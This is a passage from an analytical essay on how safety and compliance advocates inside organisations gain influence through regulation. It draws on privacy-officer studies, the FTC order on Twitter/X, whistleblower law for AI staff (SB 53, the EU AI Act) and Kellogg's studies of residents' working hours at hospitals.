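Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan argue that vague rules can make specialists powerful. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), they interviewed corporate privacy officers in the United States and four European countries, chosen for their reputation as leaders in the field. The Americans worked under the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. Companies could not use a checklist to work out what the agency would object to next, so they needed somebody who could anticipate it, and these officers had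 access to senior executives and a say in new products. In France and Spain, which had more detailed rules, privacy work more often consisted of legal formalities. A vague law is not the only source of influence, however. German officers were influential too, but German law required many companies to appoint a privacy officer and protected that person's independence.

Ari Waldman's *Industry Unbound* (2021) is much gloomier. Waldman interviewed and observed people inside technology companies, including engineers and privacy staff well below the top. Many of the privacy staff believed they were protecting users, but much of their work was filling in assessments, keeping records and running training. This work had little effect on products that other people were designing to collect data. Drawing on Edelman's theory, Waldman argues that a vague law lets the company decide what compliance means,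 and that the company chooses a meaning that doesn't interfere with its business.

The two accounts differ partly because they are based on conversations with different people. Leading privacy officers are not typical privacy officers, and anyone describing their own influence has some reason to overstate it. Waldman was closer to the engineers whose decisions the privacy staff were supposed to affect. Both accounts could even be right about the same company. A chief privacy officer might persuade the board to introduce a review of every new product, but the review might reach engineers as a form with 20 boxes to tick.

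They disagree more seriously about whether vague laws are good. Dobbin and Sutton compare American law, which prohibited discrimination against disabled people in general terms, with French law, which told employers to set aside 3 per cent of jobs for them. An employer can't meet a quota by opening a compliance office, so the French rule leaves less room for symbolic compliance. But it also gives advocates nothing to interpret when they want wheelchair ramps or better training. A vague rule helps advocates when the company is likely to accept their interpretation. The privacy leaders Bamberger and Mulligan studied were in that position, but many of the people Waldman met were not.

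### How far an advocate can stretch a rule

Suppose the security lead tells the head of product that the bank's contract requires three weeks of outside testing. This is false, because the clause doesn't specify a length. The lead could instead say that the contract requires an independent test, that two days would probably not cover the tasks the bank has in mind, and that three weeks is the lead's own estimate of what a proper test needs. This reading is broad but defensible. The head of product can see which parts come from the contract and which from the lead, and the lead's account would still be accurate if the company's lawyer read the clause aloud in the same meeting.

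A speaker can also mislead people without saying anything false. The awards described at those legal seminars may all have been real, but the audience left with the wrong idea of the risk. Lawyers have a professional duty to give clients candid advice. A security lead may have no such duty, but the head of product relies on the lead's account of the risk much as a client relies on a lawyer's advice.

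An advocate can make a serious case for exaggerating the risk of a fine. The whole company would pay the fine, and the head of product may care about only a tenth of it, so an advocate who makes it sound ten times as likely is arguably just correcting for that. If the model really is dangerous, a small deception might prevent a lot of harm.

But this argument depends on the advocate being right about the measure, and the deception makes it harder for anyone else to check. It may also harm other people. If exaggerated fear explains part of the fall in employment that Autor and colleagues found, some people went without a job because of bad legal advice. A frightened organisation may also drop the activity. After Congress passed its complicated pension law in 1974, thousands of small companies abandoned their pension plans to avoid the cost of complying. The head of product could similarly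 decide that the bank isn't worth the trouble.

Exaggeration is often imprudent as well, because advocates usually have to ask for more than one thing. Suppose that an honest request succeeds half the time. An exaggerated one always succeeds unless the lawyers check it, which happens 30 per cent of the time. If they do check, the request fails and each later request has only a 20 per cent chance. With *n* honest requests still to come, the expected number of successes is:

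$$\text{honest now: } 0.5 + 0.5n \qquad \text{exaggerated now: } 0.7(1 + 0.5n) + 0.3(0.2n) = 0.7 + 0.41n$$

Exaggerating is better, by 0.7 to 0.5, if the advocate will never make another request, but honesty is better if three or more requests are still to come. These figures are invented, but someone who works on safety at a company that releases several models a year will soon make three more requests.

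Personnel managers got away with exaggeration for years, partly because the lawyers who might have corrected them were exaggerating too, and partly because finding out how often employers lose lawsuits takes a survey of court cases. The security lead can't count on either protection, since a company lawyer can read the bank's clause in a few minutes and may be under pressure to approve the launch. Being caught would also damage the lead's other arguments. The head of product often has to take the lead's word for how dangerous a model is, and would be less willing to after learning that the lead misdescribed the contract.

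## How outside authority strengthens safety staff, and what happens when leaders resist

The bank's clause helps the security lead win one argument about one test. Some requirements last longer and change the standing of safety staff. They can create a post whose holder others must consult, force the organisation to fund the work, and give staff an outsider to ask for advice.

### A post, a budget and an outsider

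Twitter paid a $150 million penalty and accepted 20 years of supervision under an order that the Federal Trade Commission issued in May 2022. The agency had accused the company of targeting advertisements with email addresses and phone numbers that users had provided to secure their accounts, without properly telling them.

X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside or, in the Alternative, Modify* (2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of what the order demands. In it, Twitter's successor company asks for the supervision to end early. X complains that only a small group of designated officers may decide how it collects, uses or shares user information. An outside assessor, whom the agency must approve, examines its privacy and security programme every two years. The company also says the order has forced it to divert close to $17 million to "paperwork".

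A privacy officer might see these complaints as advantages. A product manager who wants to use phone numbers in a new way needs a designated officer's agreement, so the officer learns of the plan before the launch. An officer who asks for money to meet the order doesn't have to prove that the spending will pay for itself. The assessor may record a weakness that the officer has been pointing out for months, and executives can't ignore the assessor as easily as they can ignore an employee.

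Some of the $17 million in compliance spending presumably went to lawyers and assessors rather than the privacy team. An assessor's findings can also weaken the case for reform. X reports that its current assessor, FTI Consulting, found no material breach of the order and noted that the company's leaders promote a "security and privacy-minded culture". X now cites these findings as evidence that it no longer needs supervision. An employee who thought the programme was weak would find it harder to make that case after the assessment.

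### Who treats a regulator as an ally

Outsiders are of little use to safety staff who are afraid to talk to them. Gray and Silbey (2014), in *Governing Inside the Organization*, studied how people at different levels of an organisation see the officials who regulate them. They combined material from three projects. Gray spent five months working on the production floor of a unionised steel and car-parts factory in Canada. Researchers interviewed 158 drivers from 68 companies at truck stops in Massachusetts and Connecticut. Silbey and colleagues observed a university in the eastern United States from 2001 to 2007 as it built a new system for managing laboratory hazards.

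Some people in these workplaces saw regulators as a threat to their employer or their own job, some as allies in making the work safer, and some as obstacles to work that the regulators didn't understand. Gray and Silbey found that these views varied with people's expertise, their freedom to decide how to work, and how often they dealt with regulators.

| Group | Expertise | Autonomy | Contact with regulators | Usual view of regulators |
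|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory production workers | Low | Low | Low | Threat |
| Drivers employed by a company | High | Medium | Medium | Threat or obstacle |
| Professors who run laboratories | High | High | Low | Obstacle |
| University safety officers | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | Ally |
| University lawyers | Varied | High | Low | Threat or obstacle |

The people who felt threatened worked hard to look compliant. One morning Gray arrived at the factory to find the oil gone from the floor, the safety guards back on the machines and his colleagues wearing protective equipment. The next day the guards were off again and the oil was back. A colleague explained that there had been a tour. Another worker had signed forms saying he had received safety training when he hadn't, because he didn't want to be "the guy who screws up" and makes 450 people lose their jobs. His supervisor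 had told him what the visitors might ask and how to answer.

Fear of inspectors sometimes made the university's laboratories more dangerous. Staff hurrying to tidy up before an inspection occasionally poured incompatible chemicals into one container, producing noxious fumes or small explosions.

Professors were more irritated than frightened. They knew their own work well and seldom met an inspector. The Regulatory Review's *How Do Industry Insiders View Regulations?* summarises a talk about the research, in which Silbey said that people in this position tend to see regulators as obstacles who know little about the work and have little to offer.

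The university's safety managers had a very different experience. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected the laboratories and found no spill or other environmental damage, but it faulted the university for having no documented system for managing hazards and for being unable to explain why some laboratories followed the rules and others didn't. The university settled by agreeing in a consent decree to build such a system. Its safety managers and lawyer had to meet the EPA's lawyers twice a year.

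The managers soon met the EPA's lawyers much more often, without the university's lawyer. The decree required a pollution prevention programme, for example, but didn't define one. The managers asked whether an inventory of chemicals, research into less toxic solvents and a campaign to get laboratories to use them would meet the requirement. The EPA's lawyers wouldn't tell them what to do, but did tell them what other institutions had tried and how well it had worked. Both sides also swapped complaints about arrogant professors. Such conversations are probably more useful than a stern letter to a manager who has to turn a vague decree into something that professors will accept.

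The university's lawyer, by contrast, rarely spoke to the EPA outside the scheduled reports, and assumed the agency would read every document in the way worst for the university. He was sometimes so hostile that the managers had to smooth things over afterwards. An EPA lawyer who had worked with him on the settlement for years asked in exasperation, "Am I the enemy?"

Gray and Silbey hypothesise that the difference comes from the lawyer's lack of technical expertise and his infrequent contact with the agency. That seems plausible, but contact may be a result as much as a cause, because people who already see a regulator as helpful will call more often. The decree obliged the lawyer and the managers to attend the same two meetings a year, and only the managers chose to have more. A lawyer's job also includes preparing in case the regulator stops being friendly. Gray and Silbey did not measure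 whether people who saw regulators as allies complied better.

The managers also benefited from the university's leaders having agreed to the settlement. Gray and Silbey warn that employees who turn to a regulator without such support risk retaliation. At the factory, frontline workers could have a meaningful conversation with a regulator only by secretly bypassing their supervisor and forcing a formal refusal to work. A former team leader said that summer students who complained would get a worse job and might not be hired again.

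### A risk officer who wanted more risk

All this assumes the person in the new post wants what the regulator wants. American banks are a counterexample. Around 2000, regulators introduced policies to restrain banks' risk-taking, and many banks appointed a chief risk officer. UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), a notice for a talk by the sociologist Frank Dobbin, links these appointments to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

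In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) examined the banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of a currency or whether borrowers repay their loans. The data covered 157 of the largest US banks, according to *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), a blog post by Ncontracts, a firm that sells compliance software. Banks with a chief risk officer became more likely to hold large amounts of the riskiest new derivatives. Pernell, the lead author, told the University of Toronto that people had expected the appointments to reduce risky behaviour, or at least to keep bank executives out of jail.

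Pernell and her colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the officers had their own agenda of earning as much as possible for each unit of risk. If a bank's rules allow it to risk losing $100 million in a bad year and it normally risks $60 million (invented figures), a cautious officer sees the other $40 million as a safety margin, while an officer who wants to maximise returns sees it as permitted risk that the bank isn't using. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell described the second attitude: "The thinking was that this margin for error didn't serve shareholders." Derivatives let these officers bring risk closer to the limit without crossing it.

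The other explanation is *moral licensing*, the tendency to feel freer to act irresponsibly after doing something responsible. Once the bank had an officer in charge of risk, other managers may have paid less attention to the risks they were taking.

The personnel managers of the 1970s had secured their place partly by exaggerating what the law demanded. *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin 2016), an earlier version of the bank study, argues that risk officers did not need to exaggerate the law because they could present themselves as people who would help the bank make money.

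The study doesn't prove that the officers caused the extra risk. Banks choose when to appoint a risk officer, and a bank already planning to buy complicated derivatives would have had good reason to hire someone who understood them. The earlier version also considered the influence of chief executives and fund managers, who may have wanted the derivatives whatever the risk officer thought. Even if the officers only went along with the plan, creating the post did not stop it.

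The same thing could easily happen at the invented company. If the bank's contract required a "head of model assurance", the company could appoint someone from the sales department whose bonus depends on launching models on time. The security lead would then face another person with veto power, who could also officially claim to speak for safety.

### How Twitter's security staff used an order against the owner

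A regulator's order can reserve decisions for senior officers, but it can't stop those officers from resigning. Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022, five months after the Federal Trade Commission's order. By 10 November the chief privacy officer, the chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer had all resigned, and the company had no general counsel. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, later wrote that there was "no one left" with responsibility for adapting the company's data policies to the order.

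In early December Musk invited several outside writers to examine Twitter's internal records, mainly to report on how its previous managers had moderated posts. Khan described what followed in FTC (2024), a letter to Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. According to testimony the agency collected, Musk told staff to give one of these writers "full access to everything at Twitter", with "no limits at all". The writer at first received a company laptop and an internal account, and was supposed to get broader privileges than an ordinary employee.

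Longtime security staff then intervened because they were concerned that the arrangement could expose private user information and so violate the order. BNN Bloomberg (2024) identified two of them as Andrew Sayler, who had been director of security engineering, and Seth Wilson, another senior security official. They testified that they had declined to give the writer Bari Weiss direct access and had created what Wilson called a "safer alternative". In the end, other employees searched the systems on the writers' behalf.

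Khan concluded that Musk had directed employees to do something that would have violated the order, and that the order "had worked" because the employees protected users' information anyway. Once the agency's staff learned this, they asked no further questions about the episode. X says it has never violated the order, which is compatible with Khan's account.

This is unusually good evidence because it includes a specific instruction, a specific refusal and testimony from the people who refused. It still has weaknesses. Jordan had demanded documents about the agency's treatment of Twitter, so Khan had an obvious reason to show that the order had been useful. The witnesses were telling a regulator about their own compliance with its order. And security engineers would surely have disliked giving an outsider unlimited access even without an order. Sayler objected on security grounds, saying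 that Musk's instruction showed a "disregard for the overall sensitivity and security" of the systems. The order gave the staff an additional reason to refuse, which did not depend on whether Musk trusted their judgement.

Their job was easier because they controlled access to the systems and could simply refuse it, whereas most internal safety advocates need other people to act. It also helped that they found a way to give Musk most of what he wanted. The writers still published their articles, and only the method of searching changed.

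The order was less effective when staff needed others to delay a launch. Another former privacy and security expert testified that Twitter had introduced a version of Twitter Blue, its paid subscription, too quickly for the proper security and privacy review. Twitter was under the same order and had its own review process, but the people in charge of the launch didn't wait for the review to finish.

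X has since tried to end the supervision. In July 2023 it asked a court for relief from the order and for protection against the agency's plan to question Musk under oath. The company complained of an "avalanche of demands" (Chapman, 2023). It counted 16 demand letters since Musk's takeover, against about 28 in the decade or more under the previous order. The agency replied that a company that had broken one order and then lost most of its privacy leadership needed close attention. The court denied X's request.

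In May 2026, X asked the FTC to cancel the order or end it by year-end. The FTC (2026) then invited public comment on the petition. X argues, among other things, that everyone responsible for the original failures has left, that other privacy laws already require the same protections, and that the order diverts engineers from work on AI. Privacy groups oppose the petition and a coalition of 12 states led by Iowa supports it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). Comments closed on 2 July 2026, and the FTC's commissioners were then to vote on the petition.

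If X is right that other laws require the same things, its privacy staff could cite those laws instead of the order. But they would lose the regular assessment, and the agency would lose its power to demand answers within 14 days. A general privacy law is also easier to argue about than an order that names the company.

### The dispute between Attaullah Baig and Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, is also under a Federal Trade Commission order, which dates from 2020 and came with a $5 billion penalty. Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta in federal court in California in September 2025. His complaint alleges that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to WhatsApp users' data and could copy or move it without leaving a trace. He says he began warning his superiors in 2021 that this could violate the order, and eventually wrote to Mark Zuckerberg,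 the chief executive. Baig alleges that the company responded with poor performance reviews and then dismissed him in February 2025, after he complained to federal regulators.

Meta denies the allegations. It says that Baig lost his job because of poor performance, that he overstates his former role, and that his claims distort the work of its security team. The company also notes that the US Labor Department dismissed his earlier complaint of retaliation. That decision counts against his account of why he lost his job, but it doesn't settle how many engineers could see which data. Baig's claims remain unproven, and the public evidence for them is much weaker than the testimony in the Twitter case.

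The security staff at Twitter could protect users by withholding access. If Baig's account is accurate, he was asking a large company to take access away from engineers who already had it, and to build the tools to monitor them. He needed the agreement of people above him and the work of people outside his team. An equally relevant order can therefore give much less power to someone in Baig's position.

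Baig's lawsuit also shows that an employee's protection can depend on how a law is worded. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of companies with publicly traded securities when they report suspected shareholder fraud or violations of securities rules. A complaint that engineers can see users' data doesn't obviously qualify, so Baig had to argue that the security failures also meant the company was misleading its investors.

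### Protection for AI staff who report outside

This is a particular difficulty for people who work on AI, because a researcher who believes a model is dangerous may not be able to name any law the company is breaking. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

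Securities law protects some safety staff who report problems, but only if the report concerns securities law. Sarbanes-Oxley generally doesn't cover companies without publicly traded securities, which has left out some leading AI developers. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies, but in 2018 the Supreme Court held that its protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee who raises the problem with a manager first, as most would, can lose their job before that protection begins.

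California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety information. It also forbids them to punish certain employees for reporting a danger, or to use contracts to prevent such reports. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a *catastrophic risk*.

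The second possibility partly answers the open letter, since an employee doesn't have to show that the company has broken a law. But the act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also come about in one of several ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

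SB 53 also gives safety staff a route to senior leaders. Large developers have to provide a channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. A security lead whose head of product keeps saying no could use this channel to reach the board, at least about a catastrophic risk.

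If the employee sues, they have to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. Sarbanes-Oxley divides the burden in a similar way. This matters because employers in these disputes often say, as Meta does about Baig, that the employee was bad at the job.

The act protects only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who comes across a problem by accident may not be covered, and outside contractors aren't, although AI developers often hire them to test models. The act also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist, an independent researcher or a customer. California's general whistleblower law does protect any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government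 or a manager, but it doesn't cover concerns about a danger that is legal.

Suppose the head of product in the invented case decides to skip the test and hopes the bank won't notice. The security lead could tell the bank. But the bank isn't one of the recipients SB 53 lists, and breaking a contract doesn't in itself violate the act or create a catastrophic risk. If the company told the bank the test had taken place, the lead might be able to report fraud to the authorities. Otherwise, the lead would have little protection under either California law, so trying to enforce the requirement would be risky for them, even though it was so useful inside the company.

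European law protects a wider range of people. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff, and makes the employer prove that any harm to a person who reported was unrelated to the report. People can go straight to the authorities, and can go public if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger or if the authorities don't act in time. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to violations of the act from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, so people could report violations for several months before they had this specific protection.

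EU whistleblower protection covers only reports of a breach of EU law or conduct that defeats its purpose, so an employee who fears a danger that the AI Act doesn't address could still be unprotected. This may include dangers from models that a company uses only internally, because much of the act applies only once a company puts a model on the market. Many of the people who build the most advanced models also work in the United States, and if an American company fires an engineer in San Francisco, the engineer can't count on a European court to restore the job.

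Even a strong legal claim is a poor substitute for influence inside the company. SB 53 allows courts to grant temporary relief while a case is pending, but a lawsuit can take years, and an AI developer may release several models in that time. An employee who wins may get money or their old job back, but long after the launch they were trying to delay. Colleagues will also notice if the company treats that employee badly, and the next one with a concern may look for another job instead of reporting it.

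## Why an adopted rule may or may not change daily work

An advocate who avoids such a dispute and gets a measure adopted still depends on other people to carry it out. At the invented company, the head of product can book the testers, but engineers have to give them access to the model and somebody has to fix the problems the testers find. If these people keep working as before, the company will have a test report but the model will be no safer.

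Many programmes fail to change daily work, even with support from senior managers. Kellogg (2009), in *Operating Room*, cites earlier studies of employers that responded to a law by setting up complaints procedures or hiring safety engineers. Women who experienced harassment rarely reported it, and workers often kept safety problems to themselves. To learn how a rule sometimes does change what people do, Kellogg spent 15 months observing two hospitals that had responded to the same rule with nearly the same programme.

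### An 80-hour limit for trainee surgeons

Residents are doctors who have finished medical school and are training in a specialty. In the surgical departments Kellogg studied, fifth-year residents, or "chiefs", planned each patient's care. "Seniors" were in their second to fourth years, and interns were in their first. Chiefs and seniors worked about 100 hours a week and interns about 120. An intern typically worked from 4 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week and stayed overnight twice a week.

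From July 2003 the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits American training programmes, limited trainees to 80 hours of work a week. Programmes that broke this rule could lose their accreditation, but a national study cited by Kellogg found that interns complied in only 33 per cent of general surgery programmes in 2003–4. Compliance meant averaging no more than 80 hours a week in each month. Kellogg describes the other 67 per cent as "merely ceremonial compliance", which seems too harsh, because a hospital that cut its interns' hours from 120 to 85 would have failed the test despite greatly reducing their work.

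Kellogg observed the two hospitals, which she calls Advent and Bayshore, from April 2002 to June 2003. They were in the same region, had 43 and 41 surgical residents, and had equally good accreditation records. Both introduced their programmes in July 2002, a year before the rule took effect. The directors of both surgery departments supported the change because they feared losing accreditation and hoped shorter hours would attract better candidates.

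Each hospital added a night team of three residents. This made it easy to cut the number of nights that other residents spent on call. Shortening the interns' days was harder, because when the night team arrived, interns had to hand over unfinished routine work, such as admission paperwork and checks on patients after surgery, usually to a senior. By custom, junior surgeons didn't ask seniors for help with such work, and interns stayed until they had finished it themselves.

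| | Before | Plan | Advent, end of year | Bayshore, end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours, chiefs and seniors | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Weekly hours, interns | 120 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Shift changes at which interns handed over routine work | 0% | All | 91% | 0% |

The hours come from interviews, and Kellogg warns that they are somewhat idealised. The last row is more reliable because she observed 56 of the 101 shift changes herself and received detailed reports of the rest soon afterwards.

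Bayshore's programme therefore failed only partly. Its interns gained about 20 hours a week, because the directors could reduce night duty by finding more staff. The directors couldn't deliver the other 20 hours because seniors didn't accept work from interns.

### How reformers at Advent got the rule into practice

Interns at both hospitals briefly tried handing over work, then gave up. Chiefs and seniors who opposed the change gave interesting operations to interns who stayed late, and complained about the others to the staff surgeons, who had finished their training and taught the residents. Several staff surgeons told Kellogg that they spent less time teaching interns who had tried to hand over work. Interns needed these surgeons' good opinion to get their next job.

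The opponents also had a safety argument. They believed that one doctor should know everything about a patient, and that details get lost when doctors pass work to each other.

Time sheets would have helped the directors to enforce the new system by showing whether their staff were following the ACGME's rule on working hours. But the directors decided not to require them, because they worried that the ACGME could ask to see the records before the system was working.

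Both hospitals had supporters of the change above the rank of intern, 12 at Advent and 11 at Bayshore. They began talking in cafeterias, corridors and on-call rooms when no opponents were around. They swapped stories about defying the old customs and found answers to the argument that patients would suffer. They then persuaded the directors to repeat that the night team had to accept routine work, and interns tried again to hand it over. Opponents on the night team then "forgot" to do the work. When a patient turned up for an operation without the right tests, the chiefs who opposed the change blamed the intern.

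The two hospitals had followed the same course up to this point, but then diverged because of an old routine called afternoon rounds, in which each surgical team reviewed its patients. At Advent, the chief, the senior and the intern met in a conference room or a quiet part of a ward, and the night resident usually joined them for a while. At Bayshore, the intern met either the chief or the senior in the residents' lounge, where members of other teams used the computers. The lounge at Advent had a television instead of computers, so nobody held rounds there.

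Residents rotated between teams, and in some months everyone on a team happened to favour the change. At Advent, such a team held a daily private meeting that included everyone whose work had to change. Kellogg calls this a *relational space*.

Much of what these teams discussed was mundane. One Advent intern, who no longer came in at 4 a.m., had no time to write notes in patients' charts before going to the operating room at 7 a.m. The night resident offered to write them. The resident would not always have time on busy nights, so the chief agreed that the intern could write them later on those days. A night resident at Bayshore made the same offer to an intern, but one night didn't have time. The team had never discussed what to do in that case, so both the intern and the chief blamed the intern.

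Kellogg took detailed notes on 31 of these meetings at Advent. The team identified a problem with the new way of working in 61 per cent of them and negotiated a solution in 55 per cent. She saw neither happen in 22 meetings of similar teams at Bayshore.

Advent's interns kept handing over work, their opponents kept neglecting the work they were handed, and the staff surgeons grew angry about the lapses in care. The reformers could point out that handovers worked well whenever the whole team cooperated. They suggested giving an intern one of the night posts, in place of the seniors who took turns in it and resisted most. The staff surgeons at first refused because they would lose an intern's help during the day, but they gave in ten and a half months after the programme began. The senior who remained on the night team would have stood out as the only person refusing work, and began to accept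 it.

Reformers at Bayshore suggested the same swap, and the staff surgeons there refused too. But by then the reformers had stopped trying to hand over work, so the surgeons were under no pressure to reconsider.

Kellogg's best evidence against the explanation that Advent simply had a more open culture is that reformers there didn't attempt the change during rounds when an opponent was on the team. The hospital had also assigned residents to teams at random before the year began, so reformers could not have arranged to work together. But a comparison of two hospitals can't rule out every other explanation, and Kellogg acknowledges that Advent's reformers may have been more skilful or better connected.

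Her study also doesn't show whether the change was good for patients, because she measured only whether interns handed over work. Mistakes in patient care created the pressure that finally moved the staff surgeons. A safety advocate who copied Advent's reformers would have to consider whether they could defend a few months of such mistakes.

### How opponents divided the reformers

At a third hospital, which Kellogg (2012) calls Calhoun in *Making the Cut*, the reform failed even though its supporters met away from their opponents. Kellogg interviewed 16 chiefs and interns there and 14 at Advent, before the programmes started and again a year later. Thirteen of the 16 at Calhoun supported the change, compared with 10 of the 14 at Advent.

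Opponents at both hospitals tried to split the reformers by attacking the men among them. Surgeons traditionally admired the "iron man", who worked alone, never handed anything over and practically lived in the hospital. Opponents therefore described accepting help and leaving on time as feminine, and called men who did so "weak" or "girls". At Advent they stopped inviting these men to the gym, and offered friendship and better operations to those who gave up the new practices. One opponent there said he had rewarded a male intern for ignoring the new rules by letting him remove a spleen, an operation normally done by a third- or fourth-year resident.

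The men had more to lose from such insults than the women, who could never fully live up to the iron man ideal. The men could also recover their standing by changing sides. At Calhoun, the share of chiefs and interns who consistently used the new practices fell from 81 to 19 per cent over the year. Only the three female chiefs still used them consistently. The male interns had stopped, and the female interns adapted to whichever chief they worked for. At Advent, the share of consistent users rose from 71 to 100 per cent.

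Kellogg attributes the difference to the men at Calhoun, who already saw their privileges at risk and so were more anxious to distance themselves from anything that looked feminine. Three of Calhoun's eight chiefs that year were women, compared with one of Advent's seven, and one of Calhoun's three had applied for a further post in trauma surgery. On this account, the women's success made it easier to turn the men against a reform that every female chief supported.

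This explanation is plausible, but it relies heavily on two extra female chiefs, and the hospitals also differed in when they faced inspection. The ACGME had scheduled a visit to Advent for the year of Advent's programme, whereas Calhoun was not due for review until several years later. Kellogg discounts this difference because Calhoun introduced its programme a year after Advent, when the 80-hour limit was officially in force, and so should have felt more pressure. But a hospital may well worry more about an inspection this year than about a binding rule that nobody will check for several years.

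Calhoun's residents falsified the time sheets that went to the ACGME. One intern told Kellogg, "I would be a fool to report Calhoun and ruin my own training." The rule's design has a serious weakness, because the ACGME relied on reports from people whose careers would suffer if the hospital lost its accreditation. Kellogg had expected misreporting, so she asked residents which tasks they handed over or helped with rather than how many hours they worked.

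### Reforms that take decisions away from managers

The surgeons' resistance has parallels in ordinary workplaces. Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev (2015), in *Rage against the Iron Cage*, studied 816 American workplaces over 30 years to find out which personnel reforms made management more diverse. Managers have to carry out such reforms, and the researchers expected them to react very differently to two kinds of reform.

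One kind of reform limits managers' discretion over whom they hire and promote. Dobbin and colleagues put job tests, performance evaluations and grievance procedures in this group, and predicted that managers would resent losing control and resist. The other kind gives managers an active part in promoting diversity, for example through special recruitment programmes. The researchers predicted that managers would support these reforms, because people who spend time on a cause tend to conclude that they believe in it.

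Some popular formal controls meant to prevent discrimination seemed to provoke it. Suppose a manager dislikes a hiring test he has to use. He could give it only to applicants he doesn't know, or ignore the scores when a friend does badly. The employer would have a formal test, but the manager would still hire his friends. Monitoring by federal regulators or the employer's own diversity managers improved the results. A manager who expects somebody to ask about the scores has a reason to take them seriously.

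Kalev and Dobbin, in *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, report similar findings from more than 800 firms. "Paper" policies often had adverse effects, while mentoring, diversity task forces and targeted recruitment led by managers worked very well. Their results are not independent confirmation, because Kalev and Dobbin worked on both studies and the data probably overlap.

Employers also choose which reforms to adopt. A company may introduce a grievance procedure because its managers already discriminate, and its later figures will then look bad whatever effect the procedure has. Thirty years of data help researchers compare a workplace with its own past, but a company might still adopt a reform just as its problems are getting worse.

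Helping to plan a reform may not win over managers who expect to lose status when it succeeds. In the surgical study, directors at both Advent and Bayshore designed the night programme with the incoming chiefs and made them responsible for carrying it out, but many of the chiefs still fought it.

### Promises to a regulator

Research on pollution also shows the effect of monitoring. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offers lower penalties to companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Companies that accept the offer are in effect promising to police themselves, and Short and Toffel examined which ones did so.

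Sites were more likely to follow through on a promise if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, or if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through.

Close supervision helped, but explicit threats didn't. Short and Toffel's explanation is that a company that volunteers can act on its own sense of obligation, which a threat undermines. A simpler possibility is that a company may be able to end a threat just by making a promise, whereas inspectors keep coming back to see what it does. Regulators also tend to threaten companies they already distrust, so some of those promises may have been doubtful from the start.

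In the earlier numerical example, the head of product preferred paperwork to outside testing if the paperwork gave enough protection from a fine. The head of product faces a similar choice after agreeing to a test, because the company could still limit the testers' access and ignore their report. Regular inspections make such a hollow test riskier, even if the fine stays the same. A threat large enough to win formal adoption may do little afterwards unless somebody can tell a hollow test from a proper one.

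### Voluntary and compulsory security spending

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, found that health-care organisations that invested in security before suffering a failure had fewer failures later than those that invested in response to one. But early investment helped less when an outside requirement had forced it.

This is discouraging for somebody who has just used a law to get a security budget, but there are reasons to believe it. An organisation that buys a monitoring system to satisfy an auditor may switch it on and never read the alerts. Advent and Bayshore paid for the same three night posts, but only one of the two got the full benefit.

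The gap could also arise because careful organisations buy protection without being told to. Suppose 100 careful hospitals each have a 4 per cent chance of a data breach in a year, and 100 careless ones each have an 8 per cent chance. A new security system cuts the chance by a quarter at any hospital. Eighty careful and 20 careless hospitals buy it voluntarily, and a law then forces the rest to buy it.

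| | Average chance before | Average chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary buyers | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| Compulsory buyers | 7.2% | 5.4% |

In this invented case, compulsory buyers have 50% more breaches than voluntary buyers after the law, even though the system works equally well for both. The whole gap comes from selection, meaning that the groups already differed beforehand. A researcher could discover this by comparing each group's breach rate with its own earlier rate, because both rates fall by a quarter. If the compulsory buyers' rate had fallen by only a tenth, those earlier differences could not explain the whole gap.

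Even that comparison can mislead. A hospital might buy the system voluntarily because it has just hired a capable security chief, who also trains the staff and replaces old software. Its breaches would then fall for several reasons, but the comparison would attribute the whole drop to the system. Kwon and Johnson's statistical analysis can adjust for differences they measured, but how much managers care about security is hard to measure. Unmeasured differences like this could explain some or all of the gap they found.

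The comparison between voluntary and compulsory measures matters less when an advocate can't get a voluntary one. If the head of product has refused a test twice, the security lead has to choose between a compulsory test and none. A compulsory measure that works less well than a voluntary one may still be much better than nothing.

### What to do after formal adoption

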